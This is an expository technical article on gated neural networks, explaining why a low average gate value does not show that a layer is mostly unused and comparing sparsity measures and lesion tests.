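# Sparse activation in gated networks: what a low average gate value says about how much of a layer is used

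## What is a gate, and what does its average value report?

A gate in a neural network is a multiplier that the network computes from its input and uses to scale another signal. A gate near 0 suppresses the signal, and a gate near 1 passes it on almost unchanged. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced gates to the field in 1997 with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes sequences. Many open language models now have gates in every layer. Researchers who average the gate values of a trained network often get a number close to zero, such as 0.1, which could suggest that most of the network is idle.

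### Tokens, layers and units

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying simple curves. Training adjusts the multipliers, called weights. A large language model takes in text as a string of tokens, each a whole word or a piece of one, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a model given "The capital of Germany is" should assign the highest probability to "Berlin", a much lower one to "Bonn" and a still lower one to "Paris".

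Nearly all such models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends it through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each layer adds its output to the vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, a closed gate blocks only one contribution. A layer with an output near zero leaves the stream almost unchanged, and the next layer still receives everything that earlier layers added.

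A transformer layer has two parts, which papers also call layers. The attention part brings in information from other tokens. For each token, an attention head gives that token and each earlier one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of their contributions. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", four words earlier, and only attention can carry information about "keys" to the later position. A layer runs many heads in parallel. The feed-forward part processes each token separately. It computes thousands of weighted sums of the entries in the token's vector and applies a nonlinear function to each sum, which gives the output of one neuron. It then combines these outputs into a vector of the original size.

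A unit is one gated element of a layer. In a feed-forward layer it is a neuron, and in a gated attention layer it is usually one dimension (one number) of a head's output. Current models have many units. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta that has 52 layers with 19,968 gated feed-forward units each, just over a million in all, and gated attention throughout.

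### Where the gates sit

All the gates that matter here have the same form:

y = g(x) · v(x)

Here x is the input, v(x) is a signal computed from it, and g(x) is the gate. The gate takes a new value for every token, so the same unit can be almost off for one token and fully on for the next, whereas an ordinary weight stays fixed after training.

Highway networks, an early design for very deep networks, show the idea most directly. In the version that Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) tested in *Training Very Deep Networks*, each unit (they call it a block) computes

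y = H(x) · T(x) + x · (1 − T(x)), with T(x) = σ(Wx + b)

H(x) is what an ordinary layer would output, and T(x) is the transform gate. The sigmoid σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At T = 0.1, the output is one tenth new result and nine tenths copied input. The design copies input so that a signal can cross many layers without fading, and the 100-layer highway networks in these experiments trained well where plain networks of that depth did not. To get this effect from the start, Srivastava and colleagues set the bias b to a negative number before training. With b = −3 and a weighted sum Wx near zero, the gate begins at about 0.05, so highway networks start with nearly closed gates by design.

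In transformers the most common gate belongs to the feed-forward part. The older feed-forward layer has two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, and sets negative sums to zero:

y = max(0, xW₁) W₂

The gated version, SwiGLU, comes from Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*:

y = (SiLU(xW) ⊙ xV) W₂

The sign ⊙ means the two lists are multiplied number by number. Each unit now computes two weighted sums of the token's vector. One goes through the SiLU curve and becomes the gate, and the other is the signal. The third matrix adds weights, so Shazeer cut the number of units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. The gated layer still predicted missing text better. Its log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 1.636, against 1.677 for the older layer. Shazeer gave no explanation for the gain.

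Papers on these layers do not always measure the same quantity. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the gate vector, SiLU(xW), from the up-projection, xV, and the intermediate vector, which is the product of the two. A small gate value multiplied by a large up-projection value can give a product that is not small.

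Gated attention is more recent. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the output Y of the attention heads by a sigmoid gate:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

X holds the vectors that enter the attention layer. The gate can be one number for a whole head or a separate number for every dimension of the head's output. A layer with 32 heads of 128 dimensions therefore has either 32 or 4,096 gates for each token. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses one gate per head. In its formulas, the head computes its attention weights and output first, and the gate then scales that output. The gate therefore does not affect where the head attends within that layer, only how much the head adds to the residual stream.

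Mixture-of-experts models apply the same idea to much larger pieces. An expert is a complete small feed-forward network, and a router, itself a learned component, computes one gate for each expert. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, write the layer as a sum over experts:

y = Σ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x)

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router keeps the few largest gates and sets the rest to exactly 0, so the experts with those gates never run. The model in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, has 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active for any one token. The average gate adds little information here because the router's gates always sum to 1. In a layer with 256 experts, their mean is 1/256 whichever experts run.

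### Sigmoid, ReLU and SiLU

Whether a unit can be fully off depends on the curve that produces its gate. Three curves cover most cases. Each takes a weighted sum z:

- sigmoid: σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)
- ReLU (rectified linear unit): max(0, z)
- SiLU (sigmoid-weighted linear unit): z · σ(z)

| Weighted sum z | Sigmoid | ReLU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0 | −0.03 |
| −2.2 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.22 |
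| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 2.2 | 1.98 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 5 | 4.97 |

The sigmoid stays strictly between 0 and 1. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a highway layer can therefore never copy its input perfectly, however negative the sum becomes. ReLU outputs exactly 0 for every negative sum, so it is easy to count the units that are off.

SiLU is the hardest of these functions to interpret as a gate. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017) introduced it in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* as a smooth relative of ReLU. It has no upper limit, so a SiLU gate has no fully open position and there is no natural way to call it 10 percent open. For negative sums it dips slightly below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28 at z ≈ −1.28, then rises back towards zero as z becomes more negative. It equals zero only when the sum itself is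 zero, which almost never happens. Counting the inactive units of a SwiGLU layer therefore requires a threshold for "close enough to zero", and the count depends on the threshold chosen.

### From one unit to an average

Suppose a token's vector is (1, −2), and a unit has gate weights (−0.2, 1) and signal weights (1, −1). The gate's weighted sum is −0.2 − 2 = −2.2, and the sigmoid turns this into a gate value of 0.10. The signal is 1 + 2 = 3, so the unit outputs 0.10 × 3 = 0.30.

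If the next token's vector is (1, 2), the gate's sum is 1.8, the gate is 0.86, the signal is −1, and the output is −0.86. The unit's average gate over the two tokens is then 0.48, which is not the gate's value for either token.

With SiLU in place of the sigmoid, the same two sums give gates of −0.22 and 1.54. The first output becomes −0.66 because the slightly negative gate reverses the sign of the signal, which a sigmoid gate cannot do.

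The mean gate value extends this average to a whole layer. For a layer with U units and a sample of N tokens it is

mean gate value = (1 / (N · U)) · Σₜ Σᵢ gᵢ(xₜ)

where gᵢ(xₜ) is the gate of unit i for token t. A layer with 4,096 gates and a sample of a thousand tokens gives about four million numbers, and the formula reduces them to one. Qiu and colleagues report a mean of 0.116 for their best variant, averaged over all the model's layers. Srivastava and colleagues averaged less. They took the mean over the training examples only and plotted it separately for every unit, which keeps the differences between units visible.

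The mean gate value is the average of the multipliers in a layer. Its formula leaves out the signals being multiplied, so it doesn't measure how much the layer adds to the residual stream. For example, a gate of 0.1 on a signal of 30 adds 3 to the output, while a gate of 0.9 on a signal of 2 adds 1.8. The mean gate value also doesn't measure how much the model's predictions depend on the layer.

### The tempting reading

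A gate of 1 passes everything and a gate of 0 passes nothing. If gates take only these two values and their mean is 0.1, the average token opens a tenth of the units. Sigmoid gates can take any value in between, so quite different patterns of gates can have the same mean. People often take a mean of 0.1 to show that nine tenths of the layer is idle, but the mean alone doesn't establish that for either kind of gate.

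Careful researchers have published versions of the view that a low average gate value means little of a layer is used. Modern models have high activation sparsity, meaning that many of their internal values are zero or close to it, in a pattern that changes with the input. Szatkowski and colleagues describe a large portion of these values as "effectively unused, resulting in wasted computation", although their experiments then measure how many of them a model can do without. Srivastava and colleagues asked whether a trained highway network might amount to one with far fewer layers, since every layer begins training with its gates nearly closed.

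Much of the interest in sparse activation comes from the computation it might save. Based on the dimensions listed in *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the model's SwiGLU layers, with three matrices each, hold about 20.7 billion of the roughly 25.2 billion weights in its transformer layers. If nine tenths of the SwiGLU units did nothing for a typical token, most of the arithmetic for that token could be avoided.

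How we interpret a low average gate value also affects how we judge a network's capacity, meaning how much it can store and compute for its size. Idle units still take up memory, and Meta designed this model to fit within 32 gigabytes. A builder can remove units that are never used without losing anything, but removing units that are off for most tokens and needed for a few deletes abilities that an ordinary test may not cover.

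When only a few hundred of a layer's 20,000 units are on for a given word, researchers trying to explain the model's next word can examine each of those units individually. A low mean gate value doesn't guarantee that so few units are on, because the mean is also low when every gate is near 0.1. In that case, all 20,000 units could have contributed to the next word.

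## How can the same low average describe a busy layer and an idle one?

The mean gate value depends only on the sum of a layer's gates, so any two patterns with the same sum have the same mean. A small example shows how different those patterns can be. Suppose a layer has ten units and processes ten tokens, which gives 100 gate values. If they add up to 10, the mean is 0.1. Here are four ways to get there:

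- A: every gate is 0.1 for every token.
- B: one unit has a gate of 1 for all ten tokens, and the other nine units have a gate of 0 throughout.
- C: each unit has a gate of 1 for exactly one token, a different token for each unit, and a gate of 0 for the rest.
- D: one token opens all ten units, and the other nine tokens open none.

How an engineer could reduce the layer's computation depends on the case. In B, she could delete nine units without changing the output for any of the ten tokens. In C, she could delete none, because every unit is open for some token, but she could skip nine tenths of the multiplications for each token. In D, she could skip the whole layer for nine tokens but would need all of it for the tenth. In A, every unit adds a little for every token, so she could not delete or skip any without changing the output.

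### Why a small gate can go with a large contribution

Arrangement A has no gate above 0.1, so it looks like the quietest layer of the four. Yet a layer without any gates can do exactly the same computation. If v(x) is the list of signals and W_out is the matrix of output weights, then

y = (0.1 · v(x)) W_out = v(x) (0.1 · W_out)

If every gate in a layer is 0.1, the layer gives the same output as an ungated layer whose output weights are a tenth as large. Training adjusts the output weights along with the gates, so a layer with small gates may have large output weights. A unit with a gate of 0.1, a signal of 3 and an output weight of 20 adds 6 to the output, the same as an ungated unit with a signal of 3 and an output weight of 2.

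The open unit in B is also equivalent to an ungated unit, since its gate is always 1. Any gate with the same value for every token acts as a fixed weight. Only the gates in C and D let a unit contribute for some tokens and not for others, which a fixed weight cannot do.

The signal has no fixed scale either. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives the exact rule for a unit in a SwiGLU layer. Multiplying the weights that produce the unit's signal by a number c and dividing its output weights by c leaves the gate unchanged. The product of gate and signal becomes c times as large, but the division cancels this, so the layer computes the same function. Each unit can have its own c.

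For example, a unit with a gate of 0.1 and a signal of 3 has a product of 0.3. With c = 10, the signal becomes 30 and the product becomes 3. A researcher who counts products below 1 as "off" would call the unit off before the change and on after it, even though the network's predictions are the same.

Whether the gate's scale is free depends on its curve. Multiplying a ReLU's input by ten multiplies its output by ten, so in a layer with ReLU gates, one could make every gate weight ten times larger and every output weight ten times smaller. The mean gate value would rise from 0.1 to 1, but the layer would compute the same thing. The number of exact zeros would also stay the same, so it measures something the mean does not. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that SiLU doesn't allow this exchange. SiLU(5) is 4.97, but ten times SiLU(0.5) is only 3.11. The sigmoid doesn't allow it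 either, because it cannot exceed 1. With these two curves the gate's scale is fixed, but one could still make the signal larger and the output weights smaller to match.

One quantity that survives the rescaling is the size of a unit's contribution to the output:

contribution of unit i = |gᵢ(x) · vᵢ(x)| · ‖wᵢ‖

Here ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of the unit's vector of output weights. Multiplying the signal by c and dividing wᵢ by c leaves the contribution unchanged.

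Rescaling the weights in this way doesn't change what a finished network computes, but it does affect training, because the usual training methods take different steps from different scales. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) tested this on a 48-layer language model with SwiGLU layers. With rescaled weights, a training method that compensates for the rescaling came close to the unscaled model's perplexity of 28.48, while ordinary training ended 34.78 points higher than that method. The experiment used a single run per setting, but the gap is larger than the baseline perplexity. The scales in a trained network therefore partly reflect how training went, which is another reason not to treat them as a measure of importance.

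### Counting the closed gates

The simplest alternative to the mean is the exact-zero fraction, which is the number of gates equal to 0 divided by the total number of gates. It is 0 for A and 0.9 for B, C and D, so it separates a layer in which every gate is slightly open from one in which most gates are closed.

Exact zeros are rare in the activations of language models, as *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) notes, so researchers use a threshold ε:

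fraction below threshold = (number of gates with |gᵢ(xₜ)| ≤ ε) / (N · U)

As before, N is the number of tokens and U is the number of units. The absolute value is needed because SiLU gates can be negative. Without it, a gate of −0.28 would count as closed while a gate of 0.1 counted as open.

The fraction can depend entirely on ε. In A it is 0 at ε = 0.05 and 1 at ε = 0.2, so the same layer counts as fully busy at the first threshold and fully idle at the second. In B, C and D it is 0.9 at both thresholds. A fraction that barely changes with the threshold suggests that the gates fall into two groups. If it changes a lot, many gates lie between the thresholds, and any single figure reflects the researcher's choice of ε.

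There is no standard threshold for counting a neuron as active. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, used 10⁻⁴ on one task and 10⁻⁷ on another. Neuroscientists have the same problem with living cells. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes for Natural Images*, which compares models of vision with brain recordings, counted a recorded unit as active only if it produced more than four electrical pulses.

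### Use per token and use over the whole sample

Neither kind of count distinguishes B from C, because 90 of the 100 gates are closed in both. B and C differ in whether the same units are open each time, which two further measures show. A unit is "on" when its gate exceeds the threshold.

per-token use = average over tokens of (units on for that token / U)

whole-dataset use = (units on for at least one token) / U

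With a threshold of 0.05, average per-token use is 10 percent in layers B, C and D. Whole-dataset use is 10 percent in B and 100 percent in C, so a layer can use a tenth of its units on each token and still use all of them over the whole dataset. D has the same two values as C and differs only in how use is spread over the tokens. In C every token opens one unit, while in D one token opens all ten units and the other nine open none.

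Whole-dataset use grows with the number of tokens sampled. With only five of the ten tokens in C, half of the units would appear dead. A unit that responds to a rare word may open only once in millions of tokens, so a count of dead units means little without the sample size.

Leon's experiments include a real case similar to the contrast between B and C. He trained small networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons on a puzzle called sparse parity, in which the input is a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the first three. The networks differed in which of seven mechanisms borrowed from biology they used. Two of the variants, averaged over repeated runs, had almost the same share of inactive neurons for a typical input, 83.1 and 83.3 percent. But 13.9 percent of neurons were dead over the whole sample in the first variant, compared with 46.5 percent in the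 second. The second therefore used fewer neurons but used each more often, with a neuron that was not dead on for about 31 percent of inputs, compared with about 20 percent in the first.

Leon also measured how much the sets of active neurons overlap between two inputs, dividing the number of neurons on for both by the number on for at least one. This overlap is 1 for every pair of tokens in B and 0 for every pair in C. For inputs with different answers, the overlap averaged 0.25 in his network with few dead neurons and 0.38 in the one with many.

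The share of neurons that are silent for each input is easy to confuse with the share that never fire. In *Supervised Training of Siamese Spiking Neural Networks with Earth Mover's Distance*, Pabian, Rzepka and Pawlak (2022) trained a network of neurons that either fire a pulse or stay silent to recognise handwritten digits. One version used only about 15 percent of its 800 hidden neurons for each image. They say that a different subset responds to each image, in contrast to permanently inactive neurons that could be removed. That may well be right, but the index they report is the share of silent neurons per image, which would be 0.9 for every token in both B and C. They link neurons that never fire to images with an index of 1. An index of 1 means only that no neuron fires for that image, as with the nine idle tokens in D. Finding neurons that never fire requires counting how often each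 neuron fires across all the images.

### Lifetime and population sparsity

Neuroscientists have separate names for the two directions. Population sparsity describes how a whole group of neurons responds to one stimulus, and lifetime sparsity describes how one neuron responds to many stimuli. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* uses one formula for both, which it takes from the neuroscientists Vinje and Gallant:

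S = (1 − (Σ rᵢ / n)² / (Σ rᵢ² / n)) / (1 − 1/n)

For population sparsity, the values r₁ to rₙ are the responses of n neurons to one stimulus. For lifetime sparsity, they are the responses of one neuron to n stimuli. S is 0 when all the values are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero.

For each token in B, one gate is 1 and the other nine are 0. The average gate is 0.1, which squares to 0.01, and the average of the squared gates is 0.1. The ratio is 0.1, so S = 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. Every token in C gives the same result, so population sparsity does not separate B from C. Lifetime sparsity does, because the open unit in B has the same gate value for all ten tokens and scores 0, while every unit in C scores 1.

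Shuffling the gates among the units, separately for each token, turns B into C, so any measure that is computed one token at a time and ignores the order of the units has the same value in both. Similarly, shuffling each unit's gates among the tokens turns C into D, so lifetime sparsity is 1 in both. Only population sparsity differs between C and D. It is 1 in C and 0 for the one token in D that opens any units.

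The formula has no value for a dead unit, because it would divide zero by zero, and the score assigned instead can hide the difference between B and C. Leon gives a silent input the maximum score of 1 in a related measure. Scoring dead units the same way would give B an average lifetime sparsity of 0.9, since one unit scores 0 and nine dead units score 1. C scores 1, so the dead units alone would make the two arrangements look alike. It is safer to leave dead units out of the average and report their number separately.

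Leon's "lifetime sparsity" is the share of inputs for which a neuron is off, averaged over neurons. The result is the same whether you average over neurons or inputs first, so it equals 1 minus per-token use. It is 0.9 for B, C and D, so it can't distinguish them. You can't tell from the name alone whether a paper's lifetime sparsity can detect dead units.

In practice, too, the two kinds of sparsity can be only weakly related. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* models cells in the visual cortex. It computed lifetime sparsity from 1,000 image fragments and population sparsity from all 256 model cells, and describes the two as surprisingly poorly correlated for some ways of encoding images.

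### Hoyer sparsity, the Gini index and six criteria

Counting treats a gate of 0.3 and a gate of 1 alike, as long as both exceed the threshold. Two popular measures take size into account and need no threshold. For a list of n values c, Hoyer sparsity compares the sum of the values with the square root of the sum of their squares:

Hoyer = (√n − Σ|cᵢ| / √(Σ cᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. With the values sorted from smallest to largest,

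Gini = 1 − 2 · Σₖ (c₍ₖ₎ / Σ c) · (n − k + ½) / n

Hoyer and Gini are both 0 when all values are equal. With one open gate among ten, Hoyer is 1 and Gini is 0.9, the highest value it can reach for a list of ten. With two open gates, they are 0.81 and 0.8. Both change little when the closed gates are slightly above 0. If the closed gates are 0.007 and the one open gate is 0.993, as with a sigmoid, the fraction of gates that are exactly 0 drops from 0.9 to 0, but Hoyer falls only to 0.97 and Gini to 0.84.

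Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six criteria, several of which economists first proposed for measuring inequality. The table shows the results for five of the measures. The "negative sum" is minus the sum of the values, so it rises as the values shrink.

| Criterion | Exact zeros | Below a threshold | Negative sum | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
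| Robin Hood: moving some value from a large entry to a smaller one lowers sparsity | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Scaling: multiplying every entry by the same number changes nothing | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Rising Tide: adding the same amount to every entry lowers sparsity | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Cloning: duplicating the whole list changes nothing | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Bill Gates: making one entry ever larger raises sparsity | no | no | no | yes | yes |
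| Babies: adding an entry of zero raises sparsity | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

Only the Gini index meets all six criteria. Hoyer sparsity fails only Cloning, which Hurley and Rickard consider an arguable requirement when the number of entries is fixed. In arrangement C, all 100 gates together contain the same ten values as one token, repeated ten times. The Gini index is 0.9 for both, but Hoyer sparsity is 1 for one token and 0.76 for all 100 gates, so Hoyer values from layers of different widths are not directly comparable.

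The negative sum matters here because, for a fixed number of gates, it carries the same information as the mean gate value. It meets one of the six criteria. Dividing by the number of gates to get a mean makes it meet Cloning and Babies too, but it still fails Robin Hood, Scaling and Bill Gates. The Robin Hood failure explains the example. Starting from a token in B, one can move value step by step from the open gate to the nine closed ones until all ten are at 0.1, as in A. Each step makes the pattern less sparse but leaves the mean unchanged.

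The Gini index does not depend on overall scale, so a layer with every gate at 1 scores 0, the same as A. It therefore has to be reported with the mean, which does reflect the level. The Scaling criterion also covers only changes that multiply every entry by the same factor. If ten units have equal products of gate and signal, their Gini index is 0. Multiplying one unit's signal weights by ten and dividing its output weights by ten raises the index to 0.43 without changing the layer's function.

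Most importantly, neither measure separates B from C when applied to the whole layer. Hurley and Rickard require that a sparsity measure not depend on the order of the entries. B, C and D contain the same 100 numbers in different places, ten 1s and ninety 0s, so any such measure gives them the same value. Ignoring order is sometimes harmless, because a layer's units can be renumbered without changing what the layer computes, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows for feed-forward layers. But rearranging B into C gives each token a different unit, which changes the function. Detecting this change requires applying the measure to each unit separately. The Gini index is 0 for the open unit in B and 0.9 for each unit in C.

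### Effective rank

Effective rank takes the table of gate values, with a row for each token and a column for each unit, and estimates how many independent patterns it contains. Any such table is a sum of simple tables, each of which is one pattern over the units multiplied by one pattern over the tokens. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the sizes of these simple tables. One common definition, which *OpticalRec* (2026) takes from Roy and Vetterli's work of 2007, converts them to shares and takes the exponential of their entropy:

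effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ / Σ σ

*Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses another version, 1 / Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the k-th squared singular value's share of their sum. Papers that report "effective rank" may mean either version. The choice makes no difference for the four arrangements, because the common definitions all equal the ordinary rank when the non-zero singular values are equal, as *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) notes.

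In each of A, B and D, every row is a multiple of a single pattern, so the effective rank is 1, while in C it is 10. Effective rank therefore distinguishes B from C, but not B from D, in which all ten units are on for some token. A low effective rank means that the units open and close together, which can happen whether few or many of them are in use.

Some researchers, including Leon, first subtract each unit's average. Gates that never change then become zero, so A and B are all zeros and have no effective rank, while C's effective rank drops to 9. Leon's two networks had almost the same effective rank, about 12 and 11 out of a possible 1,000, despite very different numbers of dead neurons.

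Effective rank also depends on which table one measures. The gates in A have an effective rank of 1, but the signals they multiply can vary freely from token to token, so the layer's output can contain ten independent patterns.

The next table lists the values. A unit counts as on when its gate value is above 0.05, and the lifetime and population figures exclude units and tokens with no open gate.

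| Measure | A: all 0.1 | B: one unit always on | C: each unit on once | D: one token opens all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gate value | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Exact-zero fraction | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fraction at or below 0.05 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fraction at or below 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Per-token use | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Whole-dataset use | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
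| Population sparsity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lifetime sparsity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hoyer sparsity, all gates | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gini index, all gates | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Effective rank | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

No single row gives four different values. The smallest set that separates all four arrangements is a pair, population and lifetime sparsity.

### An early version: saturation in LSTM gates

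Researchers were looking beyond average gate values years before gated transformers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. An LSTM's memory is made up of cells, each with three sigmoid gates. The input gate controls what the network writes to the cell, the forget gate controls how much old content the cell keeps, and the output gate controls how much the cell passes to the rest of the network.

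Karpathy and colleagues called a gate left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9. They measured the share of time each gate spent in each state on test text, and plotted the two shares as the coordinates of a point. A gate that is always closed lies at one corner, a gate that is always open lies at another, and a gate that stays in the middle range lies near the origin.

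This method separates arrangement B from arrangement C. B gives one point for a gate that is always open and nine for gates that are always closed, while in C all ten points coincide at 90 percent closed and 10 percent open. D gives the same ten points as C, because the plot doesn't show which gates are open together. Arrangement A shows the weakness of fixed cut-offs. Its gates are at exactly 0.1, which is not below the cut-off of 0.1, so all ten points lie at the origin. If the gates were at 0.09, they would all count as always closed.

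The plots showed patterns that an average would have hidden. Several forget gates were almost always open, so their cells kept their contents for very long stretches. No forget gate was consistently closed, and no output gate was consistently open or consistently closed. Most gates in the second and third layers were close to on-off switches, while those in the first layer mostly took intermediate values. Karpathy and colleagues found this difference between layers in all their models and could not explain it.

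The same method shows that "closed" means different things in different designs. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, has an update gate that blends a cell's old content with new content. In Karpathy and colleagues' formula, a value near 1 replaces the old content. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) later applied their saturation measure to a GRU in which a value near 1 keeps the old content. A low average for the update gate would mean that a cell mostly keeps its old content under Karpathy and colleagues' convention, but mostly replaces it under the 2017 paper's.

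### Three senses of "used"

A unit in a layer can count as used in three senses. It may be on for the current token, and the number of such units determines how much arithmetic that token requires. It may be on for at least one token in a large sample, which means it isn't dead. Or removing it may make the network perform worse.

Different measures of how much of a layer is used can give very different results for the same network. In Leon's first network, about 169 of the 1,000 neurons (17 percent) were on for a typical input, and about 861 (86 percent) were on for at least one input. When he ranked the neurons by the size of their incoming weights, the top 11 (1 percent) were enough to reproduce every decision of the full network on a set of examples.

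Descriptive measures are enough to answer the first two questions, but they answer the third only when a unit's output is exactly zero for every input in a sample. Removing such a unit cannot change any output on that sample, though the unit might have become useful later in training. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examined this in networks that learn by trial and error. Removing silent neurons every 200,000 steps while the networks learned simulated movement tasks did not affect performance.

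For a unit that is on at least sometimes, no count or index is enough to tell how much removing it would matter. Suppose one unit adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Both are fully open and make large contributions. Removing either one shifts the output by 3, but removing both changes nothing. The effect of removing a unit depends on what the other units do and on whether later layers respond to the change, which the measures above don't include.

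A layer that looks well used can also belong to the weaker network. *Unsupervised Visual Feature Learning with Spike-timing-dependent Plasticity* (Falez, Tirilly and colleagues, 2019) compared a network of pulse-firing neurons with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input. The pulse-firing network was much sparser by the Hoyer measure and had no dead units, meaning filters that match no significant pattern, while the autoencoder had a fair number. Yet with 1,024 units each on a standard set of small colour photographs, classification was 67 percent correct using the autoencoder's features and 57 percent using the pulse-firing network's. The two networks learned in different ways, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of removing units, but it does show that a layer with a better sparsity score isn't necessarily more useful.

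The size of a unit's activation is also a poor guide to whether it is still learning. A common score for inactive neurons divides a neuron's average absolute activation by the average for its layer. Every unit in A, C and D scores 1, while in B the open unit scores 10 and the others score 0. In *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that resetting neurons with low scores worked in simple ReLU networks but not in newer designs. In a network learning to make a simulated dog walk, the score picked out many neurons that were still receiving large learning signals and missed others that had stopped learning. They trace the problem to design features that language models share, including activation functions other than ReLU, normalisation, and branches that merge before the activation is measured.

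Some researchers therefore report sparsity only as a description. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how a language model reasons about computer code, measured Hoyer sparsity in every layer but called it a descriptive correlate, and analyzed layers and components directly for the stronger test. Finding out whether a network needs a unit requires changing the network and measuring the loss. A lesion test closes the gates of one layer or unit, while Szatkowski and colleagues set more and more activations to zero until the model's quality drops.

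## What happens when a layer with nearly closed gates is switched off?

Srivastava and colleagues ran the first direct test of this question in 2015, on highway networks. These networks suit the test because a highway layer with all its gates at 0 passes its input unchanged to the next layer, so any rise in error comes from losing that layer's computation.

### Two networks that started almost closed

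The networks were fully connected, so each unit received all the outputs of the layer before it. Each network had 50 hidden layers. The first was an ordinary layer that turned the image into 50 numbers, and the other 49 were highway layers with 50 blocks each, or 2,450 gates in total. One network learned to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. The other learned to sort small colour photographs from CIFAR-100 into 100 classes, a much harder task. For each task, the researchers tried many random training settings and kept the network with the lowest error on its training images.

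One of those settings, the starting gate bias, was −2 in the best MNIST network and −4 in the best CIFAR-100 network. These biases give gate values of about 0.12 and 0.02 when the weighted sum of the inputs is zero. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, training made most biases even more negative.

The gate biases fell during training, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the layers became less active. In the CIFAR-100 network, the early layers had the most negative biases but also the highest average gate activity. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that a strongly negative bias makes a gate more selective rather than shutting it down.

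One gate can have a lower bias than another but a higher mean value. Suppose a gate has a bias of −4, and its weighted sum is 6 for one image in five and 0 for the others. Its value is 0.88 for the first kind of image and 0.02 for the rest, so its mean is 0.19. A gate with a bias of −2 and a weighted sum that is always 0 has a value of 0.12 for every image, so it doesn't respond to the image at all.

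### Activity on average and on one image

Srivastava and colleagues plotted each gate's mean value over the training images beside its value for one random image. In the CIFAR-100 network, most gates were active on average, but very few were active for the single image. They inferred that each image uses only a few blocks and that different images use different ones, as in arrangement C of the earlier example. The MNIST network showed the same pattern more weakly.

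If a typical image opens few gates, the gates' individual means must be low, and so must the mean gate value of the whole network. "Active on average" therefore can't mean wide open here. The individual means show that this small total is spread across many gates, as in C, rather than concentrated in a few permanently open ones, as in B.

A single image could be unusual, so the researchers also compared whole classes. For the digits 0 and 7, average gate activity differed substantially from the overall average within the first 15 layers. For two CIFAR-100 classes, the differences were sparser and spread over all the layers. If the gates had routed every input the same way, the class averages would have matched the overall average.

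Another plot showed the output of each block through the network for one image. Most outputs stayed constant over many layers and changed mainly in the first 15 or so layers for MNIST and the first 40 or so for CIFAR-100. These boundaries are rough, since *Highway Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015), a shorter report that preceded the full paper, put them at about 10 and 30.

### Closing one layer at a time

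In the lesion test, the researchers took a trained network, set all 50 gates of one layer to 0 for every input, and measured the network's performance on the full training set without retraining. They then restored that layer and repeated the test on the next one.

In the MNIST network, closing any one of the early layers raised the error significantly, but closing any one of layers 15 to 45 had almost no effect. The researchers estimated that about 60 percent of the layers did not learn to contribute to the result, probably because recognising digits doesn't require much depth. In their other experiments, ordinary networks with only 10 or 20 layers also learned the MNIST training images almost perfectly, which fits this explanation.

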